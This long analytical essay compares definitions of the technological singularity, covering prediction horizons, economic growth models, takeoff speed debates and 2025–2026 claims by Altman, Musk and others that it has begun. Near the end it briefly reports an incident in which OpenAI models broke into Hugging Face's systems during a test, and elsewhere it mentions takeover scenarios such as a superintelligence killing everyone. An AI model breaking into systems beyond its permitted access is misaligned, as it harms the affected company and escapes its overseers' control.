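If the singularity is the point beyond which prediction fails, its date depends on who is predicting. Bostrom (1997) pointed out in an e-mail, *Re: Black Goo*, that such a singularity would not occur for him if he found a way to make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if computing power exploded and change became immensely faster. Alexander Chislenko, commenting in 1998, thought this kind of singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had no useful model of how their civilisation was developing.

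Michael Lorrey went further in the e-mail debate, arguing that people's ability to imagine the future would grow with their intelligence, so the limit would move ahead of them and they would never reach it. Another member of the list replied that if the singularity begins when superintelligence emerges, it is a real event at a fixed time. This is a good answer, but only because it defines the singularity by greater minds instead of unpredictability. Vinge accepted that someone who became superhuman would see a horizon rather than a singularity. He still preferred "singularity", partly because the change might be so great that it would make no sense to speak of the same person before and after. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child.

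Prediction can also fail to different degrees. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, gave the example of the 1996 American presidential election, when nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole but people had good reason to think it very probable. Predicting in this sense means giving some possible futures a higher probability than others, and we can do that even for a world run by superhuman minds. For example, if physicists are right that no signal can travel faster than light, a superintelligence will not send a signal that does. A definition based on unpredictability therefore needs to specify what must become unpredictable, and to what degree.

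One way to make this view more precise is to separate being wrong about the future from being unable to imagine it. A contributor to the Extropians list observed that people could not predict 1898 in 1798, or 1998 in 1898, but took Vinge's worry to be that people would be unable to imagine the possibilities at all. This stricter condition fits Vinge's remark that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". It is also difficult to apply, because nobody can list the possibilities they have failed to imagine.

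A nuclear war raises a different problem, because it would be a singularity if unpredictability were enough. In the hours before a large exchange of missiles, nobody could say which governments would survive, how people would live ten years later or whether industrial civilisation would recover. Vinge would not count the war as a singularity. When the novelist David Brin set out three possible futures, including a singularity and self-destruction, Vinge identified his own idea with the singularity and discussed self-destruction as a separate possibility, although he feared that a singularity might also destroy humanity as a side effect.

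A defender of the prediction view can reply that the unpredictability must come from greater minds. This excludes the war, because ordinary people would have caused it. It also explains why prediction would fail, at least for particular actions, even with better data or more patient forecasters. The defender can answer Lorrey's moving horizon by specifying whose predictions count, for example those of the best human forecasters without superhuman help.

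But once greater minds are part of the definition, unpredictability probably adds little. Suppose that superhuman minds arrive, and people know their aims and correctly predict the main outcomes for a century. If unpredictability is a separate requirement, no singularity has occurred, even though the minds running the world are as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a chimpanzee's. That seems an odd conclusion about the event Vinge set out to describe. It makes more sense to define the singularity by the arrival of greater minds and treat the failure of prediction as an expected consequence. Vinge's two claims of 1998 fit this reading, since the second is about what superhuman intelligence would lead to. He did write in the same replies that a prediction horizon was "part of what I wanted to convey" with the word, but that may be a reason he chose the name rather than a further requirement.

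### Crossing without noticing

Vinge compares the singularity to a black hole to show that we cannot see what lies ahead. Bostrom used the same comparison in 2026 to explain why it might be impossible to know exactly when we had entered the singularity, according to The Week, which took the remark from Business Insider. In his version, a traveller crosses the event horizon without noticing.

Klainerman quotes two people who apply the same image to the present. Elon Musk said in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman said in June that "we are past the event horizon". If Bostrom is right, neither man could have known this from how the world looked. The fact that daily life seems normal would not be evidence against them either, since it would also seem normal just after the crossing.

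The comparison still allows for the date to be worked out. A physicist who knows the mass of a simple, unchanging black hole can calculate where its horizon is, so a well-informed traveller could work out the moment of crossing despite feeling nothing. We have no comparable calculation for AI. The nearest substitute is evidence about the machines themselves, and Bostrom also offered some. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but noted that AI systems could not yet learn continually. He said that working with one was like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

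Nobody can yet check the claim that we have already passed the prediction limit. If we passed it in June 2025, forecasts made then about the 2030s should turn out to be useless, but we cannot know whether they are until the 2030s. People who make this claim also cannot consistently be confident about what comes next. The Week quotes Gary Marcus complaining that Musk and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis keep insisting that AI will naturally bring an "age of abundance". That is a prediction about outcomes, so anyone who makes it has to give up at least the strong claim that nobody can see past the singularity.

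The arrival of a greater mind is easier to date. Vinge expected it to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who built the machine, but they could still test what the machine could do and then look up when they first switched it on.

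## The view that a change in the rate of growth defines it

Some writers define the singularity by how fast society or the economy changes, whatever kind of mind is responsible, because a greater-than-human mind might run for years without changing much outside its laboratory. Ray Kurzweil's definition is the best known, and economists have proposed stricter ones.

### Kurzweil's date

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil described the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He expected that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and he dated the singularity to 2045. He based the 2045 date on the falling price of computing, calculating that new machines would by then have about a billion times the power of all human brains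 in 2005.

Kurzweil expected people to merge with these machines. Neural implants would gradually take over more of a person's thinking, so the greater minds of 2045 would be partly our own. This makes it harder to say what "so fast" means. Change that would bewilder an unaided person might seem manageable to someone whose implants think a million times faster. Kurzweil could reply that the implants would have transformed human life, but then his definition depends much more on the transformation than on the pace.

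Kurzweil keeps to roughly his original timetable for AGI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026). He also still thinks of machines as part of us. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he calls putting language into a machine "a way of us expanding who we are" and expects the expansion to be exponential.

Kurzweil has rarely turned his view into forecasts of economic growth, though in a 2001 essay he wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation found that growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024, once at the start of the housing bubble and once in the recovery from the pandemic. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil blames the statistics, because gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of what an economy produces, leaves out most of the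 value of free information products. He estimated that social media gave Americans over $1 trillion of value a year but added only about $36 billion in advertising revenue to GDP.

If he is right, the missing trillion would be roughly 5% of the American economy at the time. If it built up over fifteen years, it would have added about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, which is a large error in the statistics but far too small to count as a singularity.

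### Why exponential growth contains no singularity

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" predicts that many technologies will improve exponentially. An exponential curve has no special point at which it turns sharply upwards, although Kurzweil wrote of such a "knee". If something doubles every year, a chart of the first ten years seems to turn upwards around year eight, and a chart of the first twenty around year eighteen. Kurzweil therefore can't get the date 2045 from the shape of the curve, and needs the comparison with human brains.

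Two equations show which kind of growth would single out a particular date. Let x be the level of technology, starting at 1, and let k be 0.1 per year. Technology improves at a speed proportional to its level in dx/dt = kx, and to the square of its level in dx/dt = kx².

| Years from the start | x if dx/dt = kx | x if dx/dt = kx² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.4 | 8 |
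| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |

The first curve is exponential and doubles about every seven years forever. It adds a larger amount each year, which is why people say exponential growth speeds up, but its percentage growth rate never changes. The second curve also starts at 10% a year, but its rate rises with the level and reaches 100% a year when x is 10. Its doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on. These times add up to ten years, so the curve goes to infinity at year ten.

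Any fixed power of x above 1 gives a blow-up, though it may be distant. With x to the power 1.1, it comes at year 100. After ten years that curve has reached about 2.87 and the exponential 2.72, a gap that would be easy to miss in real data. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes estimating the power directly, by measuring how many per cent faster a system improves when its capability rises by 1%. This figure is 1 for the exponential curve and 2 for the squared one. A claim that a singularity is coming would need an estimate above 1, and evidence that limits on things like memory and electricity won't soon stop the growth.

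### Two types of explosion

A third possibility lies between these two curves. Kurzweil thought that successful technologies attract bigger budgets, which makes them grow faster than exponentially. If the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially, it increases without limit, but the level of technology is still finite at every date.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a Type I growth explosion. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time. They place Kurzweil with Type I and Vinge's 1993 paper with Type II. By 1998, however, Vinge was calling very rapid change only a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

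A Type I explosion can happen if machines do every task in producing goods. Some of their output becomes more machines, so labour no longer limits production. Suppose this reinvestment expands the stock of machines by 10% a year at first, while new ideas make each machine 2% more productive every year. Ignoring wear and tear, output grows by 12% a year. After about 35 years the machines are twice as productive, so reinvestment adds 20% a year and output grows by 22%. After another 35 years, output grows by 42%. The growth rate has no upper limit, but in this example it takes about 70 years to rise from 12% to 42%.

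If machines also do all the research, they can cause a Type II explosion, because more machines find more ideas and better ideas help produce more machines. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the explosion occurs only if past ideas make new ones easier to find, which depends on the returns to research.

Complete automation is not always necessary. In another of their models, automating half of the tasks in both production and research can cause a Type II explosion if new ideas raise output enough. (Jones later noted an error in the published proof and credited Philip Trammell with the correction.) The model assumes that plentiful machine work can largely make up for scarce human work. If it can't, the tasks left to people limit growth, and an explosion requires machines to take over all of them.

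Growth of this kind does not require an AI that rewrites itself. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which data and capital alone lead to infinite output in a finite time. A larger economy produces more data, the data make machines more productive, and the machines enlarge the economy. If either data or capital is missing, growth stays finite.

### Hanson's jumps

A growth rate can also rise once and then stay at its new level. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, list this separately from both types of explosion. Their example is the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year.

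Robin Hanson uses "singularity" for jumps in the growth rate. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), written for IEEE Spectrum, he divides human history into growth modes, long periods in which the population or the economy doubled at a fairly steady pace. The number of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years. From around 10,000 years ago, farming communities doubled about every 900 years. Industry brought the doubling time of world output down to about 15 years. Growth within each mode was exponential, so the singularities were the switches between modes. Each switch took much less time than a single doubling in the mode before it.

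The switch to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the switch to industry made it about 60 times faster. Hanson projects that a similar jump from today's economy would give a doubling time between a week and a month. His rounded figures don't quite produce this range, since dividing today's doubling time of fifteen years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. Either way, the economy would grow more in a year than it now grows in several decades.

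An innovation could cause such a jump only if it affected nearly everything, because improving one small sector soon runs into diminishing returns. Hanson suggests a machine that can replace human labour, which receives about two-thirds of all income in rich countries. He thought the most likely version was a computer copy of a human brain. Factories could make such workers much faster than families can raise and educate children. Computing also gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, so the cost of a worker would keep falling, and a growing economy would spend more on improving computers. Hanson adds that, for his forecast to hold, machines need only be able to do most important mental work about as well as people, however quickly or slowly they become more intelligent.

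The evidence for the pattern is thin. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted three modes to estimates of world output going back two million years. Three modes contain only two switches, and most of the early figures are guesses based on population. A single accelerating curve, closer to the x² equation than to a series of steady rates, could also fit much of the same history. Hanson grants that it would be foolish to be confident the pattern will continue, but thinks it would also be foolish to ignore it.

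### Nordhaus's tests

If the singularity is a change in economic growth, economists can look for early signs of it. William Nordhaus did this for the United States in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021). He asked whether rapid progress in computing could make the whole economy accelerate, given that "the economy does not run on bits alone".

His answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If computers and software become 1% cheaper relative to wages and the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 1.25% more of them per worker, so a growing share of spending goes to the input that is improving fastest. If the elasticity is 0.8, firms use only about 0.8% more, that share shrinks, and labour eventually limits growth however cheap computing becomes.

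Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers and capital that improves by 10% a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. In year 80, wages rose by 200%, even though workers received a vanishing share of total income. Hanson points out in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this simulation although the rate of innovation never changes. This is a Type I explosion in the terminology of Aghion and colleagues.

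Nordhaus first checked consumer spending in 89 categories from 1929 to 2012. If buyers had shifted their spending towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest, overall growth would have risen towards the rate of the fastest-growing industries. They shifted it slightly the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. He then applied six tests to production.

| Nordhaus's test | Evidence | Result |
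|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1? | Earlier studies and recent data | Ambiguous: it is close to 1 |
| Is productivity growth rising? | 1890–2014 | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | 1948–2015 | Positive: the share has risen by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | From 1960 | Negative: the ratio of capital to output has slowly fallen |
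| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | 1960–2012 | Positive: the share has grown, though that of computer equipment fell recently |
| Are poor statistics hiding the gains? | Productivity outside the information industries, to 2014 | Negative: there is no broad acceleration |

Nordhaus dated the singularity to the point at which growth passes 20% a year. In his simulation, this happened when capital's share of income passed 80%. Extending the recent trend in a straight line, he projected that the share would reach 80% in 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share of all capital. He called such projections primitive, and a straight line assumes steady change in a process that is supposed to speed up.

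The positive result for capital's share may also have little to do with computers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats a warning that much of the rise may come from housing and from firms charging higher prices relative to their costs. The negative results have weaknesses too, since an elasticity below 1 today would not rule out a later singularity. In *Data-Driven Automation*, output can explode even if capital and labour are poor substitutes at the start, because better data eventually make machines good enough to replace people task by task.

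Nordhaus's last test is relevant to Kurzweil's complaint about GDP. If computers had improved much more than the statistics showed, the industries that use them should have had unexplained gains in productivity. Nordhaus found no broad sign of such gains, but the test would miss free services that go straight to consumers, which are Kurzweil's main example.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs a monthly successor to these tests, *Tracking the economic singularity*. Its researchers kept the tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital, and added others, including interest rates and energy use. They dropped the elasticity and the hidden gains because both are hard to estimate regularly. They also dropped the ratio of capital to output because they expect each unit of capital to eventually produce more and more in an economy run by machines. The ratio would then fall,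 so the slow fall Nordhaus found may not count against a singularity.

On 1 July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab concluded from its twelve indicators that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It rated six indicators neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. The two strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in firms' fixed assets. Both had been rising for years, and an indicator can earn a strong rating just by continuing an old upward trend, because the researchers compare it with a range centred on its 2010 level. Output growth and productivity growth, the most direct measures of a change of pace, were neutral. Only the rating for real interest rates had changed since an earlier version of the tracker, from neutral to mild. Real interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, since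 they then have less reason to save.

Other observers see a revival in productivity. Fortune (2026) quoted the economist Stephen Brown, who inferred a large contribution from AI because output in information and communication industries had risen while employment fell. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* explains that output per hour can also rise without new technology, when firms cut surplus working hours they had kept during a downturn. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports an estimate that American productivity grew about 1.9% in 2025, just below its long-run average.

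A change of growth regime should eventually be easy to detect. The Foundation for American Innovation calculated that even a single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would be far outside the recent trend, whereas 5% would not be. People would still disagree about how much growth is enough to count as a singularity. At Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year, the economy doubles in just under four years, about four times as fast as in Hanson's industrial mode, but Hanson's earlier singularities made growth at least 60 times faster.

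### Growth and greater minds apart

Suppose companies mass-produce machines that can do any ordinary job, and world output begins to double every month. No machine is smarter than a capable person, and none designs its successor. People choose what the machines do and can switch them off. This would be a singularity by Hanson's standard, but not by Good's or Vinge's. Hanson can easily accept that result, since he already counts the arrival of farming and of industry as singularities, and people brought about both without any smarter-than-human minds.

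Someone who thinks of the singularity as unprecedented will find this definition much too broad. Hanson's best answer is the size of the change. The economy would grow about 4,000-fold between one annual government budget and the next. He doubts that slow human committees would keep much influence at that pace, so full human control might not last. But on this definition, losing control would be a consequence of the growth, and the singularity would have happened even if people stayed in charge.

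The opposite case is harder for the growth view. Suppose an AI surpasses everyone at every kind of thinking, but clinical trials still take years, power stations are slow to build, and the economy keeps growing by 2% a year. This is quite possible if physical work is the bottleneck. If a job takes six hours of thinking and four hours of physical work, instant thinking cuts it from ten hours to four. Output per hour rises two and a half times, but further improvements in thinking add nothing. Aghion and colleagues make the general point that growth comes to depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve. They note that computers have become more than a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War without any acceleration in economic growth.

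A defender of the growth view might doubt that the bottleneck would last, because a superhuman AI could work out how to speed up physical work as well. Aghion and colleagues model this possibility and show that output can then explode, but they accept that the laws of physics may set a firm limit. Kurzweil could say that growth had jumped and GDP had missed it. He might be right, but he would need another way to measure growth, or nobody could check whether a singularity had occurred.

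A defender of the growth definition can also accept that there is no singularity in a year when machines solve most of the open problems in science and decide who wins every war, while GDP grows by 2%. That answer is consistent, and reasonable for an economist studying output, but it is a strange description of such a year. Kurzweil's phrase about irreversibly transforming human life would apply to that year, but it gives no threshold that anyone could test as Nordhaus tested his.

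## Can a takeoff be gradual, and has it begun?

A transformation with no threshold may have no specific date. Sam Altman has argued since 2017 that the change will be gradual, and he now says it is under way. Whether he could be right depends partly on how a takeoff is defined, and researchers have measured it in several ways.

### How long a takeoff lasts

In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) asked how long the "transition through the Singularity" would take. In a soft takeoff, it takes years, and people may disagree about exactly when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff, it takes perhaps less than a hundred hours and gives no obvious warning. Vinge counted Kurzweil's forecast as a soft takeoff, but he saw reasons to think a hard takeoff was plausible or even likely.

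Vinge's definition of the singularity does not depend on speed. A fast takeoff and a gradual one both count, provided they produce creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. He suggested that the closest comparison might be the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, which clearly happened even though nobody can say in which century.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom dropped the word "singularity" because people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses". He wrote instead about the takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Vinge's soft takeoff of a few years would be moderate on this scale. The scale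 doesn't cover a takeoff of three weeks, which falls between fast and moderate.

Bostrom also gave a formula for how fast a system's intelligence rises, described in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book. The rate equals the effort that goes into improving the system divided by how hard the system is to improve. If the effort grows tenfold while the work becomes ten times harder, the rate stays the same. The formula allows for any speed, so in Bostrom's usage, too, a takeoff can be fast or slow.

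People also disagree about when a takeoff starts. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) writes in Fortune that the term refers to the moment when AI begins to improve itself. That could come well before AI reaches the human level, so a takeoff might have started in Kahn's sense but not in Bostrom's. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, finds both of Bostrom's endpoints hard to define. She suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind, so they date the start of the takeoff early, which makes the takeoff they forecast look longer.

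### A slow takeoff would still be fast

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff.

Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, just under the 20% threshold Nordhaus used to date an economic singularity. If world output kept doubling every four years, it would be 32 times larger after twenty years. Bostrom calculated that at the average growth rate of the past half-century, a similar increase would take until about 2100. In Christiano's slow takeoff, output first doubles over four years and later doubles in one year.

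AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one apparent case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable earlier one around the beginning of agriculture, for which records are sparse. By this standard, even the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff.

In the apparent case of a fast takeoff, output took a thousand years to double, growing about 0.07% a year. It counts as fast only because growth had been much slower before. Christiano's test therefore measures how abruptly growth speeds up. An economy's growth could rise from 3% to 100% a year within a decade, and the takeoff could still count as slow.

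The blog post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and AI output triples every year. The table below shows the example with human output fixed at 1.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 1.012 | |
| 1 | 0.037 | 1.037 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.111 | 1.111 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 1.333 | 20% |
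| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years. A little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, and the takeoff would count as slow. If AI output rose tenfold every year instead, total output would grow by only about an eighth in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

The table supports the idea that a takeoff can begin while the economy looks normal, since AI adds only 2.4% to output in the first year. But nobody could be sure at that point that a takeoff had begun, because the figures up to then would be the same if AI output stopped growing after year 1.

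Yudkowsky doubts that the economy would give even this much warning. In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligence killed everyone within seconds. Christiano had argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that changes the world almost as much. Yudkowsky agrees that a slightly worse version usually comes first, but he thinks it does not follow that its effect will be almost as large. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but nothing like 10% of humans' effect on the world.

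Christiano had already argued in his 2018 essay that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas people who build AI will be trying to make it useful, so AI's usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can bring a huge range of new abilities. He also expected regulation and slow institutions to hold back weaker systems. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval and manufacture still take months.

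Their disagreement is partly about whether smooth progress in the technology leads to smooth changes in the world. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes the speed of a takeoff from its continuity, meaning whether capabilities rise smoothly or in jumps. A takeoff can be both smooth and fast, so people may not have plenty of time even if capabilities rise smoothly.

### Altman's gradual singularity

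In *The Merge* (2017), Altman suggested that people had stopped using the word "singularity" partly because it "implies a single moment in time". He expected humans and machines to merge gradually and thought the process had begun a few years earlier. He wrote that phones already directed what people did, social media feeds determined how they felt, and no one person understood the algorithms behind them any more. AI was changing people, who in turn were improving AI. He thought the merge might eventually involve electrodes in the brain or just close friendships with chatbots.

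Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, objected that Altman's merge differed from the traditional singularity, which he took to be the point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that predicting the future becomes pointless. The merge concerned human intelligence and rested on the assumption that the machines would want to bring us with them. Hudson was also fairly sure that the merge had not started.

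In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", though he still thought it would be gradual. He acknowledged that no AI system was rewriting its own code completely autonomously. But researchers were using AI to make discoveries that would help them build better AI, and he called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described other feedback loops. The economic value AI created was paying for more data centres, and he thought robots that could build other robots were not far off.

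Altman's best argument explains why people living through a takeoff might not notice it. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they ask when it will write a beautiful novel. In 2020, a description of the AI of 2025 would have sounded crazy, yet the years between felt fairly ordinary. He expects the 2030s to feel "impressive but manageable" too, even if physicists solve high-energy physics one year and space colonisation begins the next.

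The Industrial Revolution offers him some support. It was an enormous change with no sharp beginning, but a Manchester mill owner who said in 1830 that it was under way would have been right.

Altman's description of the curve is a bigger problem for his claim that a takeoff had started by June 2025. He writes that progress is exponential and always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although "it's one smooth curve". Like Kurzweil's curve, this one has no "knee" and would have looked the same from 1990, so its shape can't show that a takeoff had started.

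In 2017 he had suggested that growth might be steeper than this, because computer hardware and the number of people working on AI were both growing exponentially, and "double exponential functions get away from you fast". But the product of two exponentials is just another exponential. If hardware and researchers each double every two years, their product doubles every year, and that doubling time stays constant. In a double exponential, the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

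So Altman needs something other than the curve to mark the start, and larval self-improvement seems the obvious candidate. But engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and Altman himself wrote in 2017 that AI was figuring out how to build better chips. If any such loop is enough, the takeoff started long before 2025, so to defend a later start he has to say how strong the loop must be.

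The word "gentle" suggests both that the change will be gradual and that it will do little harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complained that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Altman does write that the safety problems need solving and that whole classes of jobs will disappear. Vinge was more hopeful about a soft takeoff than a hard one, because a hard one would strike like an earthquake and leave no time for planning. But he warned that either kind of singularity might be catastrophic.

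Altman's pace isn't especially slow either. He imagines researchers doing a decade's work in a month, which is 120 times the normal rate. Kahn placed him in the "slow—or at least, slowish—takeoff camp", which seems right if "slow" has Christiano's meaning.

Altman stated the conclusion much more bluntly in an episode of the Relentless podcast released on 25 July 2026, saying that "we're now, like, in the singularity". He said this was the moment he and others used to talk about at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way", as ABC News reported. The word "moment" doesn't fit well with his essays, but he was speaking casually. Fortune (2026) still described his singularity as a change that begins while people remain in control and life seems normal, and contrasted it with the unmistakable break that Kurzweil expects.

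### Musk's singularity and Hassabis's foothills

Elon Musk had posted "We are in the Singularity" on X three days before the podcast came out. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes a longer version in which he says that AI "is already superhuman at many things". If that is his reason, he relies on what machines can do now, while Altman relies on a process that is under way. Musk's reason is also weak, because chess programs have been superhuman at chess since the 1990s and pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic before that. Being superhuman at "many things" falls far short of Good's definition.

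Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said on 20 May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Shivam, he described the progress of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) as a dress rehearsal for it. Hassabis was saying that the singularity is near but has not yet happened. He and Musk can't both be right if they mean the same thing by the word.

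If AI progress stopped tomorrow, that would also affect the three claims differently. Musk's claim would be as strong as it is today, because machines would still be superhuman at many things. Hassabis would have been wrong that the singularity was near. Altman's claim would be hard to judge, because he has not said how far the process must go.

News reports have tended to group these statements with less relevant ones. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, which is a claim about human-level ability. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the phrase "the AI exponential" to "singularity". Axios treats the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and says that AI's architects increasingly believe they have passed it. That definition suits Altman because it puts the singularity at the start of the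 self-improvement loop, whereas Good's explosion comes later, once machines are designing better machines.

### The researchers' replies

Shivam reports that several researchers rejected Altman's claim in comments to Business Insider. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed it. Altman had recently said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which suggests that it was not doing so in July 2026. This is a good argument against Altman's claim if a singularity can begin only once machines do most of the research. It is a weaker argument against the larval version, in which people still do most of the work and use AI to do it faster.

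Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He is clearly right by Good's or Vinge's definition, since human researchers could make rapid progress without any machine smarter than they are. On a definition like Hanson's, sufficiently rapid growth would be a singularity. Yampolskiy and Altman could therefore agree about how fast AI is improving and still disagree about whether to call it a singularity.

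James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, was the only person quoted who agreed with Altman's statement. As evidence that AI had "slipped from our control", he cited the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. Altman would reject that reason, because his gentle singularity is supposed to happen while people remain in control.

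In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter write that "The term has a precise meaning." They attribute it to Vinge's 1993 paper and say it requires that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence and that the system repeatedly improve itself. They argue that today's systems meet neither condition. A language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To make a more intelligent model, people have to start another training run with new data and tens of thousands of chips.

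Vinge himself uses the term more loosely than this, so his writing gives little support to the idea that the term has a precise meaning. His 1993 paper also counts enhanced people as greater minds, and his 1998 restatement leaves out the runaway. His 2005 talk allows for a transition that lasts years and has a debatable beginning and end.

Riemer and Peter also undermine their own definition when they deny that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. If asking which is more intelligent "does not compute", as they put it, nobody can say whether machine intelligence exceeds ours, and half of their supposedly precise definition cannot be applied. They may be right about intelligence, but then they should argue that the singularity is ill-defined rather than that it has not arrived.

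Riemer and Peter's point about fixed models is stronger, but it does not alone rule out self-improvement. In Good's argument, one machine designs the next, and the first need not change. Evolution likewise produced humans from animals that could not rewrite their own genes. Whether AI is improving itself depends on who designs and trains the successor. Riemer and Peter accept that AI already helps by generating training data and writing code, but they note that people still start and direct the process.

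In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, none of the chief executives has said what they mean by "singularity", and that nobody but him seems to have asked. So he tries several definitions. He finds that people have not merged with computers through brain implants, and that they can still look ahead into the future and switch AI off. To check Good's definition, he uses ten achievements from a bet about AI. He thinks a machine as good as the best humans should manage them, and by his count, current AI could manage at most two.

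That count will go out of date as models improve, and another judge might have reached a different one. Marcus also points to companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI and later quietly hired people again. This is relevant to whether AI is transforming the economy but has little to do with Good's or Vinge's definition, since a superhuman machine could exist while most firms struggled to use it. His complaint about definitions does not depend on any of this evidence.

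Marcus doubts that our descendants will look back on a single "magic moment" as the singularity, because intelligence has many dimensions and AI has advanced much further on some than on others. He concludes that there may never be a singularity, and he considers Hassabis's talk of foothills "safer". In 2017 Altman also gave up the idea of a single moment, but he infers that the singularity can already be under way without anyone having noticed it begin.

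### What would count against it

It is reasonable to call a gradual takeoff a singularity. People have used the word in many ways, Vinge himself allowed for a soft takeoff, and many real events have no sharp beginning. Claims about gradual change can also be precise, as Christiano's test shows. His forecast will have been wrong if world output doubles in a single year before it has doubled over a four-year period.

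Altman's essays contain no comparable test. By a common rule of thumb, a recession is two successive quarters of falling output. Someone who announces a recession in its first month may be guessing, but anyone can check the figures later. If AI progress nearly stopped in 2028, Altman could say that the singularity had paused or that it had never begun, and we could not use his essays to check which was correct.

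Whether even the phrase "larval version" is accurate depends on what happens next. We call something a larva because we know what it usually turns into, and nobody yet knows what researchers' use of AI will turn into. If it leads to machines that design far better machines, historians may well date the takeoff to the 2020s, and Altman will have been right. If the gains taper off, it will have been a useful set of tools. Altman is therefore making a forecast when he says that we are in the singularity.

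His timing is also unclear. He said in 2017 that the merge had begun a few years earlier, in June 2025 that the takeoff had started, and in July 2026 that we were "now" in the singularity. These statements are consistent if they describe stages of one long process, much as people in 1800 and in 1850 could both truthfully say that industry was transforming Britain. But much of his evidence in 2017 was that people were addicted to their phones. If that was enough to show that the process had begun, we can learn very little from the 2026 announcement about what AI had become by then.

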